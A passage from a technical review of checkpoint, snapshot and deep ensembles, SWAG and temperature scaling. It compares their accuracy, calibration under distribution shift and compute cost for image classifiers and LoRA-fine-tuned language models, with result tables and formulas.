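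| Network | Single network | Ordinary checkpoints | Snapshot ensemble | Separate short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 28.02 | 26.97 | 24.19 | 24.54 |
| Wide-ResNet-32 | 23.55 | 22.81 | 21.56 | 21.38 |
| DenseNet-40 | 24.42 | 24.63 | 21.93 | 22.51 |
| DenseNet-100 | 19.25 | 19.30 | 17.41 | 18.38 |

With equal training and inference compute, the snapshot ensemble was more accurate in three of four comparisons. Its advantage was largest for the biggest DenseNet, which is hard to train from scratch in 50 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the short runs did worse than a single fully trained network for all four architectures.

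The result changes when the separate networks are fully trained. With DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, a snapshot ensemble was about as accurate as an ensemble of two fully trained networks, but took only as much training as one network. When both ensembles had the same number of members, the fully trained networks had lower error. Huang and colleagues also expected separate runs to overtake snapshots as the total amount of training grows, because each run then gets closer to full training.

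On ImageNet the benefit was small. Two cycles lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 24.01% to 23.33%, but three cycles in the same 90 epochs lowered it only to 23.96%, perhaps because 30 epochs per cycle are too few for a dataset that size.

### How many separate runs is an ensemble worth?

Huang and colleagues' statement that a snapshot ensemble is worth about two networks is easier to interpret than a difference in error, because a point of accuracy means different things on different datasets. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, turned the idea into a general measure, the deep ensemble equivalent. For a method $m$ with $k$ members, it is

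$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_m(k)\,\},$$

the size $l$ of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well. CLL, the calibrated log-likelihood, is minus the NLL after temperature scaling, so higher is better. Suppose a deep ensemble of two networks scores −0.70 and one of three scores −0.66. A snapshot ensemble of ten that scores −0.68 has an equivalent of 2.5, because Ashukha and colleagues interpolate between whole numbers.

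They apply temperature scaling first so that a method can't score better just because its confidence needed less correction. Across the ensembles they tested, the measure had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy.

Ashukha and colleagues trained 1,024 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and another 50 on ImageNet to get reliable baselines. Deep ensembles performed best, followed by snapshot ensembles and a closely related method. They scored each method by the number of independently trained networks needed to match it. On the CIFAR datasets, this number kept rising almost in proportion to the number of members for snapshot ensembles and the related method, but levelled off at a few networks for methods confined to one minimum. On ImageNet, snapshot ensembles levelled off too, which Ashukha and colleagues attributed to a poor choice of learning-rate schedule.

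On the CIFAR datasets, the methods that collect ensemble members during a training run reached a given level of performance with two to five times fewer training epochs than a deep ensemble. However, they needed many more members, and inference took up to 25 times as much compute. With a badly chosen maximum learning rate or cycle length, a snapshot method could need no fewer epochs than a deep ensemble.

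For one wide residual network on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of about 70 snapshots, which takes less compute to train, performed as well as an ensemble of 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspected that the independent networks were undertrained, which would make the snapshots look better by comparison.

They also evaluated test-time augmentation, which needs no additional checkpoints because it runs one model on several randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, a single network with test-time augmentation had nearly the same calibrated log-likelihood as a deep ensemble using the same number of forward passes on unaugmented images. All of these tests used data like the training data, so they don't show how any of the methods would perform under shift.

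*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes independent runs as exploring the possible solutions globally and checkpoints from one run as exploring them locally. This difference is smaller in fine-tuning, where separate runs also usually end up in the same loss basin.

### Fine-tuning from one pre-trained model

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested whether snapshot ensembles could be as accurate as deep ensembles under these conditions. Most of their experiments used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, either with labels (supervised) or without (self-supervised). They had five separately pre-trained models of each kind, so they could build global deep ensembles as well as local ones. The main tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, which contains photographs of 397 types of scene.

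For their snapshot ensembles, they fine-tuned the first model in the usual way, then raised the learning rate and trained it for another cycle to get the second member. They repeated this step from each new member to get the next, up to five in total. They tried many combinations of cycle length and maximum learning rate.

The table gives the accuracy of five-member ensembles in percent. The number in parentheses is the total training needed for all five members, measured in ordinary fine-tuning runs and calculated from the cycle lengths. Both deep ensembles need five fine-tuning runs, and the global one also needs four extra pre-training runs.

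| Pre-training and task | Local deep ensemble | Global deep ensemble | Snapshot ensemble | StarSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.82 | 86.04 (5) | 86.30 (5) |
| Supervised, CIFAR-10 | 97.52 | 97.69 | 97.30 (2) | 97.39 (3) |
| Supervised, SUN-397 | 62.23 | 64.65 | 63.63 (1.5) | 64.20 (1.5) |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 88.10 | 87.11 (3) | 87.63 (3) |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-10 | 97.97 | 98.14 | 97.94 (5) | 98.06 (5) |
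| Self-supervised, SUN-397 | 65.77 | 67.04 | 65.79 (5) | 66.37 (5) |

Snapshot ensembles clearly beat the local deep ensemble in two cases and were level or slightly behind in the rest. In half of the rows, they took as much training as five separate runs. An ordinary checkpoint ensemble would take only one run's training in every row, but Sadrtdinov and colleagues didn't include one.

The best trade-off between accuracy and training was on supervised SUN-397, where the snapshot ensemble gained 1.40 points with less than a third of the training. However, its maximum learning rate was 32 times the rate used for the local ensemble. The lower rate was best for a single model, but it may have left the local ensemble's members too similar.

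This points to a general bias in the comparison. Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose the deep ensembles' learning rates and training lengths by the validation accuracy of individual models, but for snapshots they report the settings that gave the best ensemble of five. Varying the learning rate, training length and weight decay across the members of a local deep ensemble raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pre-training from 87.33% to 87.60%, about level with StarSSE. StarSSE also improved, to 87.82%, when its members used different image augmentations.

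### Why later members get worse

Accuracy on test images fell with each new cycle, even though accuracy on the training images rose or stayed at its maximum. In the self-supervised CIFAR-100 experiments, an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 85.96%, and the members of the best snapshot ensemble averaged 85.27%. With long cycles and a high learning rate, the average fell to 82.52%.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that each cycle takes the model further from its pre-trained weights, so it overfits the new task and loses the benefits of pre-training. The harm was greatest when the model left the basin it started in. Snapshots do better in networks trained from scratch, possibly because those networks have no pre-training to lose.

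This affected small ensembles less, and a pair of snapshots sometimes matched a pair from a global deep ensemble. Sadrtdinov and colleagues expected that any snapshot ensemble would eventually get worse if it kept growing.

StarSSE keeps the high learning rate but stops the drift. It fine-tunes one model, then starts every other member from that model instead of from the previous member. Each of these members is one cycle away from the first model, and they can train in parallel. On CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pre-training, their individual accuracy averaged 85.79%, close to that of an ordinary model.

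Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured how much two members differed by dividing the share of images on which they disagreed by the higher of their error rates, then multiplying by 100. On the same task, the local deep ensemble scored 66, the snapshot ensemble and StarSSE both scored about 72, and the global ensemble scored 80. Models that share a whole fine-tuning run can therefore differ more than the separately fine-tuned models in a local deep ensemble, if the learning rate after the shared run is high enough. Ordinary checkpoints don't benefit from a high learning rate in this way, because the rate is usually falling when they are saved.

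Results on other tasks were mixed. On clip art, snapshots and StarSSE did about as well as or worse than a local deep ensemble, but on chest X-rays they beat even a global one. With supervised pre-training, the cycles that worked best on X-rays were twice as long as the original run, so five members took as much training as nine ordinary runs. StarSSE's individual members were also two points more accurate than the ordinary models, so longer training probably explains part of the advantage on X-rays.

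The largest experiment fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on pairs of images and text, on ImageNet. Snapshot ensembles and StarSSE both clearly beat a local deep ensemble. Each cycle was as long as an ordinary run, so all three methods used the same compute for training and for inference. The experiment did not include a global deep ensemble, because that would have required pre-training CLIP several times.

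However, a local deep ensemble may not be hard to beat. Ying and colleagues studied adapters that predict brain activity and found almost no benefit from averaging 15 models that differed only in random seed. The adapters' weights looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.026, but the changes they made to the predictions had a correlation of 0.934 across seeds. Changing the pre-trained backbone, or the layer that turns its features into predictions, produced useful differences. If local deep ensembles of language models behave the same way, a checkpoint ensemble could match their accuracy and still be barely better than a single model.

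### Corrupted images

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-100 models under shift, using CIFAR-100C. This dataset contains the test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise or heavy JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. They averaged accuracy over all kinds and levels of damage.

Ensembling snapshots with a low learning rate gave almost no benefit. In the self-supervised runs, accuracy on the corrupted images barely changed as the ensemble grew from one member to five. Even with the best settings, snapshot ensembles and StarSSE did worse than the local deep ensemble on corrupted images, although they had been competitive with it on clean images.

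The ensemble results appear only as curves, but the exact numbers given for individual members with self-supervised pre-training help explain them. The deep ensembles have the same member accuracy because they draw on the same fine-tuned models.

| Ensemble | Member accuracy, clean | Member accuracy, corrupted | Disagreement score, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local deep ensemble | 85.96 | 58.53 | 62.8 |
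| Global deep ensemble | 85.96 | 58.53 | 75.9 |
| Snapshots, low learning rate | 85.87 | 57.83 | 44.6 |
| Snapshots, best settings | 85.27 | 57.56 | 67.0 |
| StarSSE, low learning rate | 85.95 | 58.13 | 36.1 |
| StarSSE, best settings | 85.79 | 57.91 | 67.4 |

With the best settings, the members of snapshot ensembles and StarSSE still disagreed with each other more on corrupted images than the local ensemble's members did, so a lack of variety isn't the problem. Sadrtdinov and colleagues blame the members' accuracy, which overfitting reduces sooner on corrupted images than on clean ones. This is clearer in the supervised results, where StarSSE's members were slightly more accurate than ordinary fine-tuned models on clean images (84.55% against 84.47%) but less accurate on corrupted ones (56.77% against 57.46%). These differences are no larger than the variation between pre-trained models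 and seeds, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

Among the methods that need only one pre-trained model, the weight average of the StarSSE models performed best on corrupted images. It did considerably better than the local deep ensemble and also beat the ensemble of the same StarSSE models, which it had only matched on clean images. Averaging the weights of the local deep ensemble's members gave no improvement over a single model, even on clean images. Accuracy along the straight line between two of those members was too low for the midpoint to be a strong model, whereas the StarSSE models lay in a part of the basin where the points between them performed well.

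The low-learning-rate snapshots stay close together, as late checkpoints from a normal run do, so they are the part of the experiment most relevant to ordinary checkpoints. The result suggests that averaging the predictions of such checkpoints adds little accuracy under shift.

But every member in Sadrtdinov and colleagues' experiment is either the final model from the first fine-tuning run or a model trained beyond it. The ASPEST diagnostic, which found a benefit, averaged checkpoints from before the end of training. If moving away from the pre-trained weights hurts accuracy on corrupted images, earlier checkpoints might be better members than later snapshots, but Sadrtdinov and colleagues' experiment can't show whether they are.

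### Dividing a training budget

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at larger scale, in pre-training. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter language models from random weights on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They measured the NLL per token on held-out text from the same source, so there was no distribution shift. The table shows several ways of using four epochs of training.

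| Use of the four epochs | Members | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One run, final checkpoint | 1 | 3.365 |
| One run, four checkpoints from the last epoch | 4 | 3.326 |
| Two separate runs of two epochs | 2 | 3.501 |
| Four separate runs of one epoch | 4 | 3.687 |

Four checkpoints from late in the run had a perplexity about 4% lower than the final checkpoint alone, and did far better than four short runs that used the same training and inference compute. Even in a single-epoch run, averaging four checkpoints from the last 15% of training lowered the loss from 3.802 to 3.765. These results favor ordinary checkpoint ensembles, but the separate runs are a weak baseline because they were so short. Four runs of four epochs each would have been a stronger baseline, though they would have quadrupled the training compute.

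With 256 training epochs available, Mandal and colleagues could train a proper deep ensemble of eight 32-epoch runs, which had a loss of 3.048. Their own method saved 128 checkpoints from two runs with a cyclic learning rate and reached 3.003. When they limited it to eight members, so that both ensembles used the same compute at inference, it matched the deep ensemble after about 67 epochs, roughly a quarter of the training. Models that share training usually have less spread, as the late-branching law describes, but here the reduction in training compute more than made up for that.

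Their method has two other components that probably helped. It trains each new checkpoint partly to imitate the one before, and it uses held-out text to set each member's weight, whereas the deep ensemble weighted its members equally. Without the imitation, the method's loss was 3.028, still below the deep ensemble's. The learned weights favoured members that complemented one another. Of the eight checkpoints with the largest weights, only two were among the eight with the lowest individual loss.

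Training separate models becomes more useful once a single model has stopped improving. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on fixed sets of web text and found that validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, then rose. Averaging the logits of independent models reduced the rise. For the same compute, an ensemble of four models had a per-token loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width.

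They also analysed a simplified model mathematically. In it, only the error that ensemble members don't share keeps growing late in training. Averaging the members reduces this error, which comes from random features that differ between them. Checkpoints of one run would share those features, so averaging late checkpoints probably wouldn't remove the error.

### What a second run costs

Fine-tuning runs often last only a few epochs, so there is no need to split a fixed compute budget into runs that are too short. The question is whether a few more complete runs are worth the extra compute.

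As a rule of thumb, training on one example takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples for three epochs then takes the equivalent of 9,000 passes, and the four extra runs needed for a five-member deep ensemble take another 36,000. Any five-member ensemble uses 36,000 passes to answer 7,200 inputs of similar length. With 100,000 training examples, the extra training takes as much computation as answering 720,000 inputs. For a heavily used model, the training that a checkpoint ensemble saves is therefore a small part of the total, and it makes sense to choose whichever five models are most accurate.

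If a checkpoint ensemble has more members than the deep ensemble, the extra compute it uses for predictions can cancel out what it saved in training. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the method of Chen, Lundberg and Lee saved about 230 epochs of training, equivalent to about 35 million forward passes. But it used 15 forward passes per image to make predictions, while the deep ensemble used five. After about 3.5 million predictions, it would have used more compute in total. It was also less accurate.

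## Is their confidence better calibrated under shift?

Averaging checkpoints usually improves calibration under shift if the final checkpoint is overconfident, as fine-tuned models often are. In the most direct test, which used a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, averaging three checkpoints from one run lowered ECE on shifted data by almost five percentage points, slightly more than averaging three separate runs did. But in a second test, temperature scaling, which divides one checkpoint's logits by a constant, worked about as well with only one forward pass.

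### Ensembles of separate models

In the best-known study of calibration under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers from random weights on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tested the classifiers on images with 16 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. Most methods had a similarly low ECE when the damage was light, but a deep ensemble of ten separately trained networks had the lowest ECE when it was heavy. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its calibration on badly damaged images, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come only from its size.

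They also tried temperature scaling on a single network, using held-out source images to choose the constant. It worked well under light damage, but the network's ECE rose considerably as the damage got worse. Even then, the scaled network was better calibrated than the unscaled one.

Ovadia and colleagues' networks started from different random weights, so they disagreed more than checkpoints from one fine-tuning run would. More recently, Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks with natural shifts, such as new camera locations or hospital scanners. Some models started from random weights, and others were fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large pre-trained models such as CLIP. The fine-tuned models were much better calibrated under shift, and a separate check on model size suggested that pre-training was the reason.

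Their ensembles combined three models drawn at random from this pool and were better calibrated under shift than individual models, regardless of the recalibration method. Ensembles of fine-tuned models did best. But a random draw can combine different architectures or different foundation models, so these ensembles are closer to a global deep ensemble than to an ensemble of three checkpoints.

Roschewitz and colleagues also compared two methods, scaling either each model before averaging or the finished ensemble. Scaling the models first consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted data, while scaling the ensemble gave a lower ECE on source data for five of the eight tasks.

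This is probably because averaging lowers confidence and scaling afterwards raises it again. Suppose three models are each scaled to be 80% confident on source data, matching their accuracy. Their ensemble is right 82% of the time but only 77% confident, because the models sometimes disagree. On the target data, its accuracy falls to 60% and its confidence to 66%. It is underconfident by five points on the source and overconfident by six on the target. Scaling the ensemble to fit the source would raise its confidence to 82% there and perhaps to 71% on the target, which would remove the source error but nearly double the target error, to 11 points. Checkpoints could also be scaled individually before averaging, but the benefit would probably be smaller because they disagree less.

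Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated pictures of textures to the source images used for recalibration, about one for every ten source images. For single models, this lowered calibration error under shift but sometimes raised it on the source data. It often made ensembles worse calibrated on both.

### Three checkpoints from one LoRA run

In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) compared a checkpoint ensemble with a deep ensemble. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, on six question-answering tasks with between 640 and 9,430 training examples. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, and the checkpoint ensemble averaged the latest three. The deep ensemble combined three separate LoRA runs from the same pre-trained model.

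The table shows how each model performs, after 5,000 updates, on test questions from its own task. Each cell gives the single checkpoint, the checkpoint ensemble and the deep ensemble, in that order. Accuracy and ECE are in percent.

| Task | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 67.4 / 67.4 / 68.0 | 31.2 / 29.7 / 24.7 | 3.15 / 2.58 / 2.46 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3 / 65.5 / 68.2 | 31.0 / 27.0 / 21.9 | 3.28 / 2.36 / 2.32 |
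| ARC-Easy | 84.7 / 85.8 / 85.8 | 13.4 / 9.8 / 9.9 | 1.26 / 0.80 / 0.83 |
| Winogrande, medium | 73.4 / 73.6 / 75.0 | 23.0 / 17.4 / 17.9 | 1.51 / 0.87 / 1.18 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 / 79.1 / 79.3 | 16.1 / 12.4 / 13.3 | 0.99 / 0.76 / 0.87 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 / 86.3 / 86.8 | 4.0 / 1.2 / 3.5 | 0.35 / 0.33 / 0.34 |
| Average | 76.1 / 76.3 / 77.2 | 19.8 / 16.3 / 15.2 | 1.76 / 1.28 / 1.33 |

The deep ensemble was more accurate, but the two ensembles were similarly calibrated on average. The deep ensemble had clearly lower ECE only on the two smallest datasets. The earliest of the three checkpoints came from update 3,000. With four examples per update, the model had by then seen each of the 640 examples in the small Winogrande dataset about 19 times. That checkpoint was probably already overconfident, so including it in the ensemble could do little to correct the overconfidence of the other two.

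To measure calibration under shift, Yang and colleagues tested the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with six other sets of questions. The two ARC sets contain multiple-choice questions similar to those in OpenBookQA. The other four come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and differ more from the training data.

| Shifted test set | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 / 67.9 / 69.0 | 22.2 / 17.7 / 18.5 | 1.30 / 1.03 / 1.15 |
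| ARC-Easy | 77.7 / 77.4 / 77.0 | 15.8 / 12.1 / 13.4 | 1.04 / 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Computer science | 42.0 / 41.1 / 41.9 | 34.2 / 29.1 / 30.4 | 1.90 / 1.55 / 1.74 |
| Engineering | 41.2 / 38.7 / 41.9 | 38.4 / 32.5 / 31.7 | 2.19 / 1.72 / 1.95 |
| Law | 37.4 / 37.7 / 38.0 | 35.2 / 32.1 / 32.7 | 2.12 / 1.94 / 2.04 |
| Health | 48.3 / 48.2 / 48.4 | 34.2 / 29.0 / 31.0 | 2.09 / 1.74 / 1.95 |
| Average | 52.4 / 51.8 / 52.7 | 30.0 / 25.4 / 26.3 | 1.77 / 1.46 / 1.62 |

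The checkpoint ensemble had lower ECE and NLL than the single checkpoint on every set. It also had lower NLL than the deep ensemble on every set, and lower ECE on five of the six. It was no more accurate than the single checkpoint, so the improvement came from better confidence estimates. Its average ECE was still poor, at 25 points.

The checkpoint ensemble probably did better than the deep ensemble because two of its members had trained for less time, while all three members of the deep ensemble had trained for the full 5,000 updates. If so, stopping earlier might help as much as averaging, and another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests it can. They trained on 80% of the OpenBookQA data and used the rest to choose the checkpoint with the best accuracy. That single checkpoint had an average ECE of 19.2 on the same shifted sets, well below the checkpoint ensemble's 25.4 in the table,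 and was about a point more accurate.

The training schedule and the choice of shifts limit how far the results generalise. The runs lasted 10,000 updates with a linearly falling learning rate, so at update 5,000 the rate was still about half its peak. Checkpoints from the end of a completed schedule would be more alike. Yang and colleagues noticed that checkpoint ensembles helped slightly more early in training. The shifts are hard to interpret. The OpenBookQA model scored higher on ARC-Challenge than the model trained on ARC-Challenge itself, so this shift did little harm. The low scores on MMLU may partly reflect harder questions.

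The published results also give two different ECEs for the checkpoint ensemble on OpenBookQA, 12.4 in the results for unshifted data and 10.1 beside the shifted sets, although both should describe the same model. A one-point lead over the deep ensemble is therefore not very meaningful. The improvement over the single checkpoint is larger, and it also appeared with Mistral-7B, another open language model. On unshifted data, averaging checkpoints lowered Mistral's ECE on all six tasks, from 12.5 to 10.2 on average.

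### Would a temperature do the same job?

The main objection to these results is that any method that lowers confidence will improve the calibration of an overconfident model. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant $T$, lowers confidence when $T$ is above 1. $T$ is usually chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. If the logits for two labels differ by 3, the model's confidence is 95%. With $T = 2$, the difference falls to 1.5 and the confidence to 82%. The top label never changes, so accuracy stays the same, and prediction still takes only one forward pass.

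In principle, averaging checkpoints has an advantage over temperature scaling under shift. Temperature scaling applies the same formula to every input, whereas averaging lowers confidence most where the checkpoints disagree, and they tend to disagree more on shifted data. A fair test therefore compares a checkpoint ensemble with a final checkpoint whose temperature was fitted on source data.

Yang and colleagues ran a version of this test with the OpenBookQA model trained on 80% of the data. They used the remaining 20% both to choose the best checkpoint, which stands in for the final one, and to fit its temperature. The table gives ECE in percent.

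| Test set | Single checkpoint | Checkpoint ensemble | Single, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (source) | 9.8 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.2 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Computer science | 22.0 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| Engineering | 20.7 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Law | 28.4 | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Health | 23.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| Average of the six shifted sets | 19.2 | 14.5 | 14.7 |

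On average, the two methods were almost equal under shift. NLL was also close, at 1.19 for the checkpoint ensemble and 1.20 for the scaled checkpoint. The ensemble did better on the two ARC sets, and temperature scaling did as well or better on the four MMLU sets. Ovadia and colleagues' results would suggest the reverse, since their source-fitted temperatures did worse as the shift grew. But the temperature scaling results varied much more between runs, with standard deviations of around five points on the MMLU sets, compared with about one or less for the ensemble.

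The choice of OpenBookQA also favoured the checkpoint ensemble. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on unshifted data for all six tasks, temperature scaling had the lower ECE on every task except OpenBookQA. Average ECE was 18.0 for the single checkpoint, 15.2 for the checkpoint ensemble and 6.4 for the scaled checkpoint. On both ARC tasks, the ensemble had the same results as the single checkpoint, probably because the best checkpoint was the first one saved and there were no others to average with it. But temperature scaling also had a much lower ECE on both versions of Winogrande, where the ensemble did differ from the single checkpoint.

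The experiment doesn't include a temperature-scaled checkpoint ensemble. If both methods had a temperature fitted on the source, any remaining difference under shift would have to come from something other than a uniform reduction in confidence. Ashukha and colleagues made this correction for every method with their calibrated log-likelihood, but only on unshifted images.

Fitting a temperature requires held-out labels, and setting aside a fifth of the training data for them slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks. Averaging checkpoints needs no labels beyond the training set, which is an advantage when examples are scarce. But someone with enough source data to fit a temperature would need a good reason to run three forward passes instead of one.

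Recent studies confirm that a temperature's value depends on the data used to fit it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted separate temperatures to several groups of predictions for 33 related models. This lowered calibration error for 31 of them when the test examples came from the same pool as the fitting examples, but for only 21 when they came from a dataset left out of the fitting.

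In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a temperature-scaled medical vision-language model had an ECE of 3.6% on chest X-rays from a new source, while an ensemble of LoRA adapters trained with different random seeds had an ECE of 7.8%. However, the scaled model's ECE was computed on only 732 of the 861 target questions, so the temperature was probably fitted on the other 129. The adapters' accuracies on the new source also ranged from 52% to 92%, and averaging the adapters gave only 73%. The comparison suggests that a few target labels can be very useful for calibration, but it provides little evidence about temperatures fitted only on the source.

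### Other methods for LoRA

Yang and colleagues included checkpoint ensembles as a baseline for their method, Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA estimates how much each LoRA weight could change without making the model fit the training data much worse, and averages predictions over that range. It uses one checkpoint, but each prediction takes more computation than a single forward pass. In their first shift test, its average ECE was 16.5, compared with 25.4 for the checkpoint ensemble. In the later test with held-out data, the gap was smaller, at 12.9 against 14.5.

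Newer methods have made the checkpoint ensemble a less impressive baseline on unshifted data. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports ECEs of 2.1% to 9.2% on six commonsense tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, using four random samples per input. Its training set-up may differ from Yang and colleagues', so the figures aren't strictly comparable with theirs. *EulerLoRA* (2026) includes a snapshot ensemble and separately fine-tuned models among its baselines, but snapshot ensembles behave differently from ordinary checkpoints.

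### SWAG: sampling models around the checkpoints

SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, uses checkpoints in another way. Instead of averaging their predictions, it estimates a probability distribution from their weights and draws new models from it. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start with a trained model and continue training at a constant, fairly high learning rate. At regular intervals, usually once per epoch, they update two running averages, one of each weight and one of its square. The first gives the centre of the distribution, $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$. Together, they give the variance of each weight:

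$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \text{diag}\bigl(\overline{\theta^2} - \theta_{\text{SWA}}^2\bigr).$$

If a weight has values of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 at three checkpoints, its centre is 1.2 and its standard deviation is about 0.16.

Weights also tend to change together, so SWAG stores how far each of the last $K$ checkpoints was from the running average at the time. These differences form the columns of a matrix $\hat D$. To draw a new model, SWAG computes

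$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\,z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D\,z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ contain random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The second term varies each weight separately, and the third moves the weights along directions that training explored. The final prediction is the average over several sampled models, each of which needs its own forward pass.

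Maddox and colleagues reported higher likelihood than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But likelihood improves with accuracy as well as calibration, and the centre of the distribution is often more accurate than the final checkpoint.

Onal, Flöge and colleagues applied SWAG to the LoRA weights of LLaMA-2-7B in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024). The table shows their accuracy and ECE results in percent, averaged over four shifted test sets.

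| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 47.0 | 10.6 | 1.20 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 47.1 | 11.2 | 1.20 |
| SWAG | 50.6 | 15.9 | 1.39 |
| Ensemble of five SWAG models | 53.2 | 10.3 | 1.18 |

SWAG was more accurate than the single model but worse calibrated on all four sets. The model at the centre of its distribution had an ECE of 29.0. Sampling around that centre nearly halved the error, but it remained higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. An ensemble of five SWAG models was more accurate than the single model and about as well calibrated. Onal and colleagues describe their approach as more robust to shift, which is true of its accuracy but not of single-run SWAG's calibration.

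The single models may have had too little training. On unshifted ARC-Challenge questions, they scored 57.8%, compared with 66.3% for Yang and colleagues' single model, which had the same base model and LoRA rank. SWAG's extra training may therefore partly explain its higher accuracy and its overconfidence.

### Fine-tuned language models in the WILDS benchmark

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested SWAG and deep ensembles on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts. It used a signed version of ECE, which subtracts confidence from accuracy in each bin without taking the absolute value. A positive result means the model is mostly underconfident, and a negative result means it is mostly overconfident.

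Three of their tasks involved fine-tuning convolutional networks, for example to recognise animals in photographs from new camera locations. On these tasks, ensembles were more accurate and generally better calibrated than single models, even though all their members started from the same pre-trained weights. Ensembles of SWAG models generalised particularly well but were more overconfident than ordinary deep ensembles.

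The results were different for DistilBERT, a small language model that Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned to detect toxic comments and to predict star ratings for Amazon reviews. Deep ensembles were no more accurate than single models on either task, and their calibration was about the same. SWAG was the least confident method on both tasks. Its calibration was among the best overall, but it was underconfident on the Amazon reviews.

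They suspect that the ensembles failed because all their members stayed close to the pre-trained weights and ended up in the same loss basin. Too little training probably wasn't the cause, because the toxic-comment models made about 84,000 updates and the animal classifiers about 97,000. Onal and colleagues used a much larger language model and also found almost no benefit from a deep ensemble under shift. Yang and colleagues did find a benefit, but their single models were far more overconfident, so even a little disagreement between ensemble members had more overconfidence to correct. A method for fine-tuned language models can therefore match the calibration of a local deep ensemble and still be little better calibrated than a single model.

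### When averaging lowers confidence too far

Averaging improves calibration only if the fall in confidence is not too large. Suppose the final checkpoint is overconfident by $o$ percentage points, and averaging lowers confidence by $d$ points without changing accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is then $o - d$, and it is smaller than before only if

$$0 < d < 2o.$$

If a model is 84% confident and 80% accurate, lowering its confidence by less than eight points improves its calibration. Lowering it by ten points leaves the model underconfident by six points, which is a larger error than the original four points of overconfidence.

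Shift usually increases overconfidence, so an average that is underconfident on the source may be well calibrated on the target. But Seligmann and colleagues found that when single models were already fairly well calibrated on shifted data, ensembles tended to become underconfident. They concluded that ensembles are reliably less confident than single models, but not necessarily better calibrated.

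Checkpoint ensembles appeared to lower confidence far too much when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on two-label tasks. For the larger version of RoBERTa on BoolQ, the ensemble raised ECE from 8.0% to 15.6% and left accuracy almost unchanged. They suspect that the results differ from LLaMA's because RoBERTa's classifier has an extra layer and dropout.

A calculation error may be a better explanation. If the ensemble was underconfident throughout, its BoolQ accuracy of 84.3% and ECE of 15.6% imply an average confidence of about 69%. The same calculation gives about 69% for RTE, MRPC and CoLA, three other tasks with accuracies between 83% and 88%. Three checkpoints that are each confident and usually right would have to disagree implausibly often to produce such a low average. Accidentally applying softmax twice would explain the pattern, because it limits confidence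 on two-label tasks to $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. If every BoolQ prediction were at that limit, the NLL would be 0.47, which matches the published figure. The LLaMA results don't have this problem. The checkpoint ensemble's confidence was about 97% on the small Winogrande task, which also has two labels.

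## Do checkpoints help a model decide when to abstain?

Checkpoints help a model decide when to abstain if the data resembles its training data. A model can keep the final checkpoint's answer and abstain when earlier checkpoints gave a different one. In tests on four sets of photographs, this rule picked out wrong answers better than the final checkpoint's own confidence did, and almost as well as a deep ensemble of ten networks. None of those tests measured abstention under distribution shift, where a model can give an unfamiliar input the same wrong label throughout training. The rule would miss that error because the checkpoints would all agree.

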